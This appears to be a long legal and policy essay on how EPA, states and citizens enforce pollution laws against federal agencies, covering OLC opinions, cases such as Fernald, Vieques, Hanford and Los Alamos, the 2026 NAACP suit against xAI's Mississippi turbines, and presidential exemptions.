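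In *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997), OLC accepted the Defense Department's test but found that the Clean Air Act met it. The Act's 1970 definition of "person" left out federal agencies. Congress added them in 1977, and the House committee responsible wrote that EPA could use its enforcement powers to "impose sanctions against any Federal violator". OLC found nothing about fining agencies in the records of the 1990 amendments, but reasoned that Congress had only added new enforcement powers to a section that already applied to agencies. That seems right, because exempting agencies in 1990 would have required an exception to a definition that named them.

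OLC gave the committee report more weight than a court could have given it in a case like Fernald, since *Lane v. Peña* bars judges from finding a waiver of immunity in legislative history. OLC explained in a later opinion, *EPA Assessment of Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (2000), that sovereign immunity protects the government from outsiders and does not apply when one federal agency fines another. EPA therefore needs a clear statement from Congress, but not the unequivocal waiver that a state needs.

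### The President's power to review a fine

OLC approved the fines because it thought the Clean Air Act gave the President the opportunity to review the dispute, a condition OLC had set in the 1989 Air Force case. An accused agency gets a hearing, can consult EPA's Administrator before the fine becomes final, and can take its complaint to the President, who may use any procedure to resolve it.

One clause prevents courts from reconsidering the "validity, amount, and appropriateness" of a fine when the government sues to collect it. The Defense Department argued that this clause also stopped the Attorney General from reducing a fine. OLC replied that it restricts only the courts.

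As in 1989, OLC avoided the objection to lawsuits between agencies by noting that the Attorney General can decline to sue for the penalty. The Attorney General can also refuse to file a challenge for the agency that owes it. OLC expected the few agencies with their own lawyers not to sue either, but the Tennessee Valley Authority sued EPA about three years later.

OLC considers these fines constitutional because the President has control over them, and that control also makes them easy to cancel. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter for violating an EPA order, but OLC wrote in a footnote that a pending citizen suit would not stop the President from telling EPA to suspend, withdraw or change the order. A neighbor who sued the Army for defying EPA could therefore see the order withdrawn partway through the case.

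### The 2000 opinion on fuel tanks

The Defense Department challenged EPA's power to impose fines again in 1999, in a dispute over underground storage tanks. It argued that Congress had rewritten the waste law's main waiver after the Fernald decision but had left the separate waiver for tanks unchanged. OLC answered that both waivers concern fines sought by outsiders. EPA's own power comes from another clause of the 1992 Act, which covers every part of the waste law.

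The Department also objected to EPA's field citations, which work like traffic tickets. A base can sign the citation and pay a small fine. If it refuses, EPA withdraws the citation and decides whether to start a formal case. The Department complained that formal fines could be more than ten times as large, so a commander with a good defense might pay rather than insist on the President's right to review the matter. OLC did not consider this coercive and compared it to a plea bargain.

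The Department of Defense also argued that no agency could lawfully spend its appropriations on fines without specific permission from Congress. OLC disagreed, treating a lawful fine as an ordinary cost of running a program unless Congress forbids the payment. Congress can therefore let EPA impose a fine while stopping the Army from paying it. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2000 had just barred the Department from paying environmental fines that no law had "specifically authorized". OLC did not interpret this provision because neither side had addressed it.

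Both opinions appear to remain in effect. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the air, waste and drinking water laws as laws that allow EPA to fine federal agencies. In March 2026 EPA filed a hazardous waste penalty order against Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, according to AI Analytics' copy of an EPA enforcement record, *THE U.S. NAVY (NAVAL STATION NORFOLK)*. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not concern such fines, but its broad view of the President's control is consistent with OLC's condition.

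### From inspection to final order

If an EPA inspector finds leaking drums of solvent at an Army depot, EPA may start by describing the problem and asking the depot to correct it, in either a warning letter or a notice of violation. EPA classes both as informal enforcement. Neither opens a case before a judge, so people living nearby may never hear about the leak if the depot cooperates or EPA stops pursuing the matter.

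What EPA can do next depends on the statute. If the depot had exceeded the limits in its water permit, EPA would usually have no power to order a correction or impose a fine. It would instead negotiate a compliance agreement in which the depot promises to take certain steps on a schedule. But EPA can issue orders over some oil spills. In May 2023 it issued an emergency order under the Clean Water Act to Travis Air Force Base in California over oil leaking into a creek. The Air Force had noticed the oil by October 2021 but did not report it until February 2022, according to FedCenter's *EPA Enforcement Actions and Press Releases*.

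Executive Order 12088, which President Carter signed in 1978, requires agency heads to request enough money in their budgets to meet pollution standards. If EPA and the agency cannot agree on a remedy, the Administrator can ask the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, to settle the matter. This procedure does not replace fines and other sanctions. Federal officials may not promise money that Congress has not provided, so EPA wants each agreement to require the responsible official to seek any extra funds. Most environmental statutes excuse an agency if the President asked for the money and Congress refused, but EPA calls such cases "extremely rare".

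The waste law covers the leaking drums, so EPA can threaten a fine while it negotiates. If the two agencies agree, EPA files a settlement and a final order together, which opens and closes the case at the same time. EPA used a quick version of this procedure at Norfolk. Outsiders may learn of the case only after the terms are fixed. However, EPA forbids its staff to bargain over press releases, so the Army cannot make silence a condition of settling.

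If the talks fail, EPA files a complaint that proposes a fine. The depot has 30 days to answer and can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, where EPA must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. Either side can then appeal to EPA's Environmental Appeals Board.

A company that lost before the Board could go to court, while a federal agency first has the right to confer with EPA's Administrator. Hooks set out the procedure for drinking water cases. The head of the agency has 30 days after the Board's decision to request a conference, which may be conducted entirely by letter. The Administrator normally issues a written decision within another 30 days, and it is added to the case file. EPA put the conference at the end of the process so that, until then, its regional staff could pursue an agency just as they would a company. An agency that settles gives up its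 right to the conference.

In drinking water cases, "any interested person" can also ask a federal court to review the fine within 30 days of the final order. The court can increase the fine only if the Administrator abused her discretion, so this review is a narrow check on EPA's leniency toward other agencies.

If the Army still will not accept the result, the dispute moves outside EPA. Executive Order 12146, which President Carter signed in 1979, requires agencies whose heads the President can fire at will to take an unresolved legal dispute to the Attorney General before going to court. OLC usually answers for the Attorney General, as it did in 1997 and 2000, but it does not publish all its opinions. The President can also intervene directly. By this point a complaint is on file, so an outsider might notice that the case has stalled, but the White House has no general duty to announce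 that it told EPA to drop a fine.

Executive Order 12580, which President Reagan signed in 1987, gives the Defense and Energy Departments most of the President's Superfund cleanup powers at their own sites. EPA needs the Attorney General's agreement before it can issue a Superfund cleanup order to another agency, so the Justice Department can block such an order.

EPA still treats Executive Order 12088 as binding. The other two also appear to be in force, though later Presidents have amended the Superfund order.

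### Fort Wainwright and the size of a fine

Fort Wainwright, an Army post in Fairbanks, Alaska, gets its heat from an old coal-fired plant. In 1999 EPA began a Clean Air Act case over the plant and proposed a fine of about $16 million. The Act requires EPA to consider the size of the violator's business and the economic benefit of the violation when setting a fine, and the two sides disagreed over whether either factor could apply to the Army.

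A company's economic benefit from breaking the law is easy to see. If it puts off buying a $10 million filter for five years and earns 4 percent a year on the money, it gains about $2.2 million. A fine has to exceed that amount to make the delay unprofitable. An Army post earns no profit and cannot invest money that Congress has not given it. Size of business is even harder to apply to the Army, because a formula designed to make fines noticeable to large companies could produce enormous fines.

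The Army can reasonably be said to benefit economically from postponing a filter, because it can spend the money on something else in the meantime and the government as a whole can delay borrowing it. On June 5, 2003, in *U.S. Army, Fort Wainwright Central Heating & Power Plant* (2003), EPA's Environmental Appeals Board held that being a federal agency did not by itself exempt the Army from either factor, and sent the case back to the administrative judge. The Board issued no later significant decision in the case.

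OLC noted in 2000 that a Senate committee had approved a bill requiring the Defense Department to get specific authorization before paying any environmental fine of $1.5 million or more, or a fine of any size based on economic benefit or size of business. Under that bill, even if the Board had rejected the Army's argument against using those two factors, the Army could not have paid a fine based on them without specific authorization.

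Fort Wainwright has since paid much smaller fines under other programs. Ellis (2011), in *Fort Wainwright Paying Fine For Violation of Clean Drinking Water Law*, reported a fine of more than $79,000 for failing to close three facilities by a 2005 deadline. Three years later the Army agreed to pay nearly $160,000 over its fuel tanks, according to KUAC's *Army OKs Fines, Better Underground Storage Tank Oversight in Deal With EPA* (2014). EPA's *Fort Wainwright pays $233,000 penalty for hazardous waste violations* (2024) announced that penalty more than three years after an inspection in August 2021.

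Those three fines total about $472,000 over 13 years. They concerned different rules, so they do not show that the Army ignored a particular fine, but they evidently did not make the post careful about environmental law in general. KUAC (2026) reported in March that the Army had canceled its plan to replace the heating plant.

### Red Hill and Rocky Mountain Arsenal

In November 2021, fuel from the Navy's Red Hill storage tanks in Hawaii contaminated the drinking water at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam. In 2023, EPA completed a consent order with the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military fuel. FedCenter lists the order's main requirements as emptying and closing the tanks safely and running the base's water system properly, and does not mention a fine.

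The military began draining the tanks in October 2023 and had removed nearly all of the roughly 104 million gallons by early 2024. Permanent closure was expected to take several more years. This is a better outcome than most compliance documents produce, but EPA's order was only partly responsible. The Defense Department had decided to close Red Hill before EPA completed the order, and the state of Hawaii had also ordered the Navy to drain the tanks. The order mainly gave EPA a say in how the Navy did the work.

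At Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a former chemical weapons site in Colorado, EPA used the threat of a fine to recover money from the Army without suing it. The Army had agreed to reimburse EPA for overseeing the cleanup but stopped in 2015, saying it had no legal authority to pay. In 2020 EPA filed an administrative complaint under the Superfund law seeking $11.5 million in penalties. According to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the Army eventually agreed to pay $10.2 million, which covered EPA's costs in full, and a federal court approved the revised settlement in September 2024, nine years after the payments stopped.

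### Recent fines and changes in policy

EPA's annual reports on federal facilities describe selected cases but don't give total fines. The table combines cases from the 2024 report, EPA's *Federal Facilities FY 2022 Annual Results* and FedCenter's list. The Hawaii entry also relies on AI Analytics' *Aliamura Miltary Reservation AOC*, which records a final order with no penalty.

| Site | Fiscal year | Law | Fine |
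|---|---|---|---|
| Eareckson Air Station, Alaska | 2022 | Hazardous waste | $206,811 |
| Washington Aqueduct, Washington, DC | 2022 | Hazardous waste | $60,191 |
| Naval Undersea Warfare Center, Keyport, Washington | 2024 | Hazardous waste | $4,500 |
| Fort Wainwright, Alaska | 2024 | Hazardous waste | $233,300 |
| Coast Guard Air Station Kodiak, Alaska | 2024 | Hazardous waste | About $18,000 |
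| Three Army water systems, Hawaii | 2025 | Drinking water | None |

These five fines total about $523,000. In fiscal 2025, EPA's cases against all violators produced $652 million in penalties, according to EPA (2026). Hino Motors alone accounted for $449 million of that, and the largest penalties generally come from court cases, which EPA cannot bring against an agency. Even so, the fines in the table are tiny compared with a military budget and are more likely to embarrass a base commander than to change Pentagon spending.

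In the Eareckson case, the Air Force also broke a settlement. It had stored more than 55,000 pounds of hazardous waste without a permit, and it then did not meet all the terms of the settlement. The Air Force produced the missing closure plan after EPA sent another notice of violation. If it had ignored the notice, EPA could not have asked a judge to enforce the settlement.

Federal sites are inspected more consistently than they are fined. In fiscal 2024, all 117 federal sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste received their required annual inspection. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA relies on compliance agreements, and it reported that by fiscal 2022 the rate of serious permit violations at federal sites had fallen 64 percent from its 2018 level. EPA credits its outreach and agreements, but state regulators worked on the same sites, so EPA's effect is hard to separate from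 theirs.

Since then, EPA has become less inclined to punish violators in general. In December 2025 its enforcement office issued a "Compliance First" memorandum that favors quick correction over punishment, according to National Law Review's *EPA Issues "Compliance First" Enforcement Policy* (2025). Administrative penalties had already fallen. Between January 20 and September 30, 2025, they were 16 percent lower, after inflation, than in the same period under President Biden, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group. In *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative counted 2,257 administrative cases that ended without a federal penalty in President Trump's first year back in office, against 1,813 in a comparable year under Biden. Part of the increase is because EPA closed more cases overall.

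These figures cover all violators, so they do not show whether EPA has become more lenient toward federal agencies in particular. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* describes two main federal-facility settlements. The first, the Hawaii order, carried no fine. The second, a compliance agreement with the Forest Service over sewage plants at two national forests in Virginia, resolved a Clean Water Act case in which no fine was possible.

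EPA also reorganized its enforcement office in 2025, and Inside EPA's *EPA Implements Program Office Reorganizations, Amid Uncertain ORD RIFs* (2025) reported in November that the changes were complete. EPA still lists a Federal Facilities Enforcement Office on its organization chart. E&E News' *EPA advances restructuring, moves Energy Star program* reported that EPA's separate land office, which handles cleanups, shrank from ten suboffices to five and condensed its federal facilities suboffice.

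## Lawsuits by states and citizens

States and private citizens can sue a federal agency, but the Justice Department does not let EPA do so. A judge can fine the Army for each day it ignores a court order and hold its officials in contempt, while EPA can only appeal to the Attorney General or the White House if the Army ignores an EPA order. States and citizens also choose their own cases, so they can sue over a site that EPA has decided to leave alone.

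### What a plaintiff can win

A plaintiff can ask a judge to declare that the agency has broken the law. A declaration does not force the agency to act, but it settles an argument about what the statute requires and makes it hard for the agency to tell Congress that it needs no money for compliance. An injunction orders the agency to comply and is backed by coercive fines. Under some statutes, states can also collect punitive fines.

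RCRA also lets a state or citizen sue over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, even if nobody has broken a specific rule. This helps at old military sites, where the dumping may have been legal at the time.

Small groups can afford these cases largely because winners usually recover their legal costs. A suit over a weapons plant can last for years, and the government has plenty of lawyers.

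### Notice, standing and the Superfund bar

A plaintiff must usually send the 60-day notice to the polluter, EPA and the state. RCRA requires 90 days for an endangerment claim but lets a plaintiff sue over a hazardous waste violation immediately after giving notice. Courts enforce these rules strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), the owners of an Oregon dairy farm had proved at trial that a county landfill was violating RCRA. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the owners had notified the county, but not EPA or the state, before suing.

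The delay gives regulators a chance to act. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* describes how a 2025 notice to plastics manufacturers near Seadrift, Texas, led the state to investigate and file its own suit. A government suit blocks a citizen suit if the government pursues it diligently, but this rule protects federal polluters less than companies because the Justice Department never sues federal agencies.

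Private plaintiffs must also have standing, meaning that the violation has harmed them and that a court can remedy the harm. Standing is difficult to show if the violation is over. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine paid to the US Treasury does not remedy the harm to a plaintiff who complains only of past violations. Two years later, in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, the Court allowed such a fine where the pollution was continuing when the plaintiffs sued, because the fine would deter Laidlaw from polluting their river again.

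There is still dispute over how closely a plaintiff must connect its injury to a particular emission. Beveridge & Diamond's *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region* recounts a 15-year case against ExxonMobil, which ended in June 2025 when the Supreme Court left a $14.25 million Clean Air Act penalty in place. Iowa, West Virginia and 25 other States (2025) had asked the Court to take the case, objecting that the lower court had accepted injuries of a kind that the company's emissions merely "could have" caused. A state enforcing its own permits rarely has this problem, because it has an obvious interest in its own laws.

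In 1986 Congress amended the Superfund law to bar federal courts from hearing most challenges to a cleanup until it is finished, so that lawsuits would not delay the work. The Ninth Circuit applied this bar in *McClellan Ecological Seepage Situation v. Perry* (1995), a suit by neighbors of an Air Force base near Sacramento under the waste and water laws. The court reasoned that new requirements for the old waste pits would interfere with the cleanup under way. It acknowledged that the bar could postpone a hearing for years or even decades.

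An agency can gain protection from lawsuits by starting a Superfund cleanup, but the protection is limited. In 1993 the Tenth Circuit let Colorado enforce its hazardous waste law at Rocky Mountain Arsenal during the Army's Superfund work, because the state was applying its own law and was not challenging the Army's plan. In a 1999 case about Fort Ord in California, the Ninth Circuit held that the protection does not cover long-term remedies chosen under Superfund's section on federal facilities. It still covers shorter emergency work at such sites.

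### Bombing without a permit at Vieques

Even a plaintiff who proves a continuing violation may not get an injunction. For decades the Navy trained its pilots on Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico. Some bombs missed their land targets and fell into the sea, and the Navy sometimes aimed at targets in the water. Puerto Rico's governor, Carlos Romero Barceló, and others sued in 1978.

The trial judge held that a bomb dropped in the water was a "pollutant" under the Clean Water Act and that the Navy needed a permit. But he found no appreciable harm to the water and thought that stopping the exercises would damage national defense. He told the Navy to apply for a permit and let it keep bombing in the meantime. The First Circuit reversed, reasoning that the Act forbids any discharge without a permit, so a judge could not weigh harm to the water against harm to national defense.

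In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by eight votes to one. Justice Byron White wrote that judges have traditionally been free to decide whether to grant an injunction, and that Congress does not take away this freedom without making its intention clear. He distinguished the case from *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Court had stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish called the snail darter, because only an injunction could achieve what the Endangered Species Act required. The Clean Water Act, he reasoned, exists to protect water, not the permit process, and the Navy's bombs had not measurably harmed the water.

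Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress had already decided that nobody may discharge pollutants without first getting a permit. His objection is serious because the permit process is how a regulator finds out whether a discharge is harmful. A judge who excuses a polluter because no harm has been proven is doing the regulator's job with less information.

White answered in part that an injunction was not the only way to secure compliance, since the Act also provided for fines and criminal penalties. The Fernald decision, from which White dissented, later ruled out punitive fines against federal agencies under the Act. Neither majority addressed the resulting gap, in which a judge may decline to stop a federal discharge because other penalties exist, even though the penalty most likely to matter cannot be imposed on federal agencies.

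The Court required the trial judge to reconsider the Navy's reprieve if it became clear that no permit was coming. By then Puerto Rico's environmental board had refused the certificate that the Navy needed for its permit, and the Navy was contesting the refusal. The exercises went on until 2003. Political protest after a bomb killed a civilian guard in 1999 did more to end them than the lawsuit did.

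### Hanford's moving deadlines

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons, including the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. This work left about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. On May 15, 1989, the Energy Department, EPA and Washington signed the Tri-Party Agreement. It set a cleanup schedule of about 30 years with enforceable deadlines, called "milestones", and combined the state's powers under hazardous waste law with EPA's under Superfund.

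The Superfund penalties in agreements of this kind are modest. The standard terms that EPA and the Energy Department adopted in 1988 allow up to $5,000 for the first week of a missed obligation and $10,000 for each later week, or at most $515,000 for a full year. The 1992 Act gave Washington State stronger powers, and the state has fined the Department $500,000 for a tank waste spill in 2007 and more than $1 million in 2020 for withholding data from state regulators.

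The main plan for the tank waste is to turn it into glass, and the 1989 schedule called for this to begin by the end of 1999. The three parties postponed the date repeatedly. In 2008 Washington sued the Department over the delays, and in 2010 the case ended in a consent decree that required the treatment plant to begin work by 2019. The Department missed some of the decree's deadlines too. In 2016 a federal judge gave it until 2023 for the less radioactive waste and 2036 for full operation of the plant. After further extensions because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department began making glass in October 2025, about 26 years behind the original schedule.

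In January 2025 the three parties completed another large revision after several years of mediated talks. It requires the Department to begin treating the most radioactive waste by 2033 and to empty 22 more tanks by 2040.

Much of the delay came from engineering problems with the plant that no court order could solve, so the delay alone does not show that the agreement failed. A coercive fine is useful only when an agency can comply but chooses not to. The agreement and the decree did give the state a part in each renegotiation, and they forced the Department to justify each delay, in later years to a judge.

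Washington did better with a narrower claim. In 2015 the state, the watchdog group Hanford Challenge and a pipefitters' union sued over chemical vapors from the tanks, which workers blamed for lung and brain damage. In 2016 a judge refused a preliminary injunction, partly because the Department was already supplying workers with clean air to breathe. Under a 2018 settlement, the Department agreed to keep the protections in place while it tested a system for destroying the vapors, and the government paid $925,000 toward the plaintiffs' costs.

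### Los Alamos and a fine that became roads

New Mexico has relied more on its own administrative orders. In 2002 its environment department ordered an investigation and cleanup of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department and the University of California, which then ran the laboratory, challenged the order in court. The parties settled the dispute in March 2005 with a consent order that set a December 2015 deadline for the whole cleanup.

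The laboratory missed that deadline by a wide margin. In May 2016 Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a local group, sued the Department over the missed deadlines. The next month the state replaced the order with one that had no firm end date and relied on targets the state and the Department would negotiate each year. In 2018 a federal judge held that the new order had made the group's request for an injunction moot but let its claim for civil penalties for the past delays continue. The group settled in 2022.

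New Mexico's largest penalty arose from a drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter. In February 2014 the drum burst in an underground repository near Carlsbad and released radioactive material. That December the state proposed fines of about $54 million against the Energy Department and its contractors at the two sites. The final settlement, in January 2016, was worth about $74 million, but the Department paid it as funding for projects, including repairs to the roads that waste trucks use. The Department seems to have objected more to paying a fine than to the amount, as Ohio's lawyer had said of agencies in the Fernald case.

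By 2021 New Mexico had decided that its 2016 order was too weak, and the state sued the Department to end the order. They settled in 2024 by revising it. In November 2025 the state announced that chromium from the laboratory had spread through the groundwater beneath the neighboring Pueblo de San Ildefonso. The Department expects the cleanup to last into the 2040s.

### The Justice Department's claim to a veto

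All of these plaintiffs assumed that the government could oppose their suits in court but could not cancel them. In June 2026, in a case against a private company, the Justice Department argued that it could end a citizen's environmental suit. *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* (King, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Department had made that argument in court.

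xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and now belongs to SpaceX, runs a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14, 2026. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that they allege xAI installed at least 27 turbines in 2025 without air permits, and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The plaintiffs want pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) reports that the suit concerned 69 turbines by October.

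The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, sets out the government's argument. The Clean Air Act gives a right to intervene in any citizen suit "at any time". The Department reasoned that an intervener becomes a full party, and that a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. It concluded that once the government had joined as a plaintiff, it could end the entire case, whether or not the NAACP agreed.

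That last step is doubtful, because a plaintiff can ordinarily drop only its own claims. The Department cited *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government end a fraud suit that a private person had brought in the government's name. But the fraud statute expressly lets the government dismiss such suits, as the Department acknowledged in a footnote. The Clean Air Act has no such provision, and plaintiffs who use it sue on their own behalf.

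The Department also relied on *Gwaltney*, the 1987 decision on past violations. The Supreme Court had imagined EPA agreeing not to fine a polluter in return for some costly improvement, and a citizen then suing for the fines EPA had given up. The Court thought such a suit would undermine EPA's judgment about the public interest. In Southaven, though, EPA had obtained nothing from xAI that a citizen suit could upset. The Department answered that the government had considered the matter and decided against any enforcement, and that this decision was itself a way of exercising its responsibility.

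The Department argued under Article II that fines payable to the Treasury punish an offense against the public, so deciding whether to seek them is an executive power. In its view, a citizen who seeks them over the government's objection is using power that belongs to the President. To avoid this problem, it asked the court to read into the statute a right for the government to dismiss such suits. It accepted that people can sue under civil rights and antitrust laws, because those plaintiffs recover their own losses. King reports an expectation that the theory would spread to those fields, but the Department's distinction gives a reason to exclude them.

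Finally, the Department said the suit threatened military operations. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a declaration that xAI's Grok was one of only three advanced models suited to critical work across secret and top-secret networks. Stanley also said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a recent operation. But the Department did not ask the judge to weigh this evidence. It maintained that its reasons were irrelevant and that a court had no power to review them, which would mean the government could have ended the suit with a weaker reason or none.

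### The plaintiffs' reply

The NAACP first argued that the Act gives the right to intervene to EPA's Administrator, not to the Justice Department or the administration as a whole, as E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* reports. This reading is correct, because the clause refers to "the Administrator". The Department's memorandum substituted "the United States" when quoting it. But the argument helped the plaintiffs little, because in July the Department told the court that Administrator Lee Zeldin supported the motion.

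They also suggested that the government could join as a defendant or file its views as a friend of the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). This more modest role fits the next sentence of the statute, which provides that a judgment in a citizen suit does not bind the United States unless it is a party. That provision suggests that Congress expected these cases to reach judgment without the government's involvement.

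The diligent prosecution rule is a bigger problem for the Department. It lets the government block a citizen suit by bringing and pursuing its own. If the government could block a citizen suit simply by objecting, it would never need to bring its own to do so. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* raises this difficulty and notes that no court had adopted the government's central argument, which departs from earlier federal positions. The Department replied that the rule would be unconstitutional if it forced the executive to prosecute someone to stop a citizen from doing so. That may be a reason to strike down part of the Act, but it does little to show what the Act means.

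The history is also disputed. The Department found no early American tradition of citizens suing for fines that go entirely to the Treasury. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Access to Justice* points instead to suits in which private people with no injury of their own enforced federal law for a share of the money. Nobody at the time objected that these suits infringed the President's powers. The NAACP has a stronger claim of injury than those plaintiffs, since its members say that the turbines harm them. However, the modern fraud statute, the main surviving example of such suits, supports the government's position on control because it lets the government take over the case or end it.

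### The October 2026 orders

The judge, Debra Brown, did not rule on the motion for four months. On September 18 the government appealed, treating the delay as a refusal. In a supporting brief, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that Grok would "effectively cease to function" if the judge shut down the turbines. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case.

On October 19 Brown allowed the government to intervene but refused to dismiss the suit. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, quotes her order in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would let the United States dismiss a citizen suit unilaterally, and said she did not share the government's constitutional doubts. Lin quotes her as also concluding that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments "for whatever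 reason, decline to enforce" the Act.

*DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Brown also held that the September appeal was premature and told the government to file a proper pleading by October 23 if it wanted to take part. The government responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Brown had rejected this argument four days earlier, so the filing looks like preparation for a proper appeal.

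On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also rejected two constitutional objections to the citizen-suit section, one based on Article II and the other on the rule against giving government power to private parties. She wrote that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." Neither order decided whether xAI had violated the Act.

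Her answer on Article II relies on *Laidlaw* for the premise that a fine paid to the Treasury can remedy a private plaintiff's injury by deterring more pollution. The Justice Department has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrong. The Fifth Circuit may be receptive, since eight of its judges signed an opinion in the 2024 ExxonMobil case warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven disagreed, but partly because the government had supported that suit. Brown's orders are careful and probably right on the statute, but they come from one trial judge in a circuit that is closely divided on the constitutional question.

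### If the polluter were a federal agency

The Justice Department wrote in its motion that the citizen-suit sections of the Clean Water Act, RCRA and Superfund are similar to the Clean Air Act's. These sections authorize suits against federal agencies as well as companies. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a victory for the department could extend to other statutes.

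Suppose people living near an Army base sue the Army for running a boiler without a permit. The Justice Department would defend the Army. Under the department's theory, it could also intervene for EPA as a plaintiff and dismiss the case, so the Army's own lawyers would decide whether the suit went ahead. But intervening would conflict with the department's argument, made since the 1970s, that the United States cannot be on both sides of a lawsuit. The department could avoid this conflict by staying on the Army's side and arguing that the executive branch has decided not to enforce the permit rule against the base.

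The constitutional part of the Department's argument would be weaker in such a case, because it depends on fines that go to the Treasury, and citizens generally cannot win those from an agency under the air and water laws. Neighbors who seek only an injunction against a boiler want protection from its smoke, so their suit is much closer to the private suits that the Department accepts. But the Department also argued that its right to dismiss covers the entire case, including any request for an injunction. The difference would therefore help the neighbors only if a court rejected that claim.

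The theory also conflicts with the waivers of sovereign immunity. Congress consented to suits in advance and for every case when it named the United States as a possible defendant in the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit section, which PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §7604* reproduces. If the executive branch could cancel each suit as it arrived, the defendant could withdraw that consent whenever somebody relied on it.

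States would keep more of their power than private groups would. The Department accepts that states may enforce pollution laws, citing a long history of cooperation between state and federal officials. New Mexico's orders and Washington's fines rest on state law that Congress has told agencies to obey. But a state that sued under a federal citizen-suit section, as Ohio did over Fernald, would face the same veto as the NAACP. If the vetoed suit concerned water pollution, the state would have to seek an injunction under its own law, because states cannot collect punitive fines from agencies for water pollution. A judge could refuse the injunction, as the judge did at Vieques.

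## Presidential exemptions and military secrecy

In the xAI case, the Justice Department claimed it had the power to dismiss environmental suits, but the trial judge could not find that power in the statute. When the polluter is a federal agency, the government may not need it, because Congress has expressly let the President exempt federal sites from most pollution laws. While an exemption lasts, the agency has no duty to comply. Military secrecy leaves that duty in force but can keep a plaintiff from getting or using the evidence needed to prove a violation.

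### The exemption clauses

The exemption clauses in the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and RCRA share most of their wording. The President may exempt an executive agency's site or pollution source after determining that this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". None of the statutes sets criteria for this determination, as the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) points out. An exemption lasts up to a year, and the President can renew it any number of times by making a new determination each time.

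A shortage of money can justify an exemption only if the President specifically asked for the funds in the budget and Congress failed to provide them. The President therefore cannot leave a project out of the budget request and then exempt the agency because it lacks the money. Even if Congress refuses a request, the agency must comply until the President grants an exemption. For agencies that have neither the money nor an exemption, the Congressional Research Service suggested in 1990 that courts might make their orders conditional on funding, or that the general government fund for court judgments might pay.

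The clauses differ mainly in what the President can exempt.

| Statute | What the President can exempt | What the President cannot waive under the clause | Separate power to exempt types of military equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | A source of emissions | Standards for new sources; limits on hazardous air pollutants, unless a stricter test is met | Yes |
| Clean Water Act | A source of discharges | Standards for new sources; standards for toxic pollutants and for waste sent to sewage plants | Yes |
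| RCRA | A waste management facility | Nothing | No |

The equipment power lets the President issue regulations exempting whole classes of property, such as weapons or aircraft, that are "uniquely military in nature". Every three years, the President must reconsider whether the regulations are needed. Superfund's clause is narrower than the other three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002), it covers only Defense and Energy Department sites, requires a national security reason, and states that cleanup should still proceed as quickly as practicable.

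All three clauses in the table also contain a requirement that the President report each exemption to Congress every January, with reasons. According to notes in the U.S. Code, this requirement ended in May 2000 for the air law and RCRA. President George W. Bush still notified Congress of a waste exemption in 2003, in a message reproduced by the American Presidency Project.

Presidents have rarely used these powers. KLCC's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026) reports fewer than a dozen Clean Water Act exemptions. In 1980, President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military site in Puerto Rico, from RCRA and other environmental laws. In January 2008, President Bush exempted Navy training exercises from a coastal protection law that uses the same "paramount interest" test.

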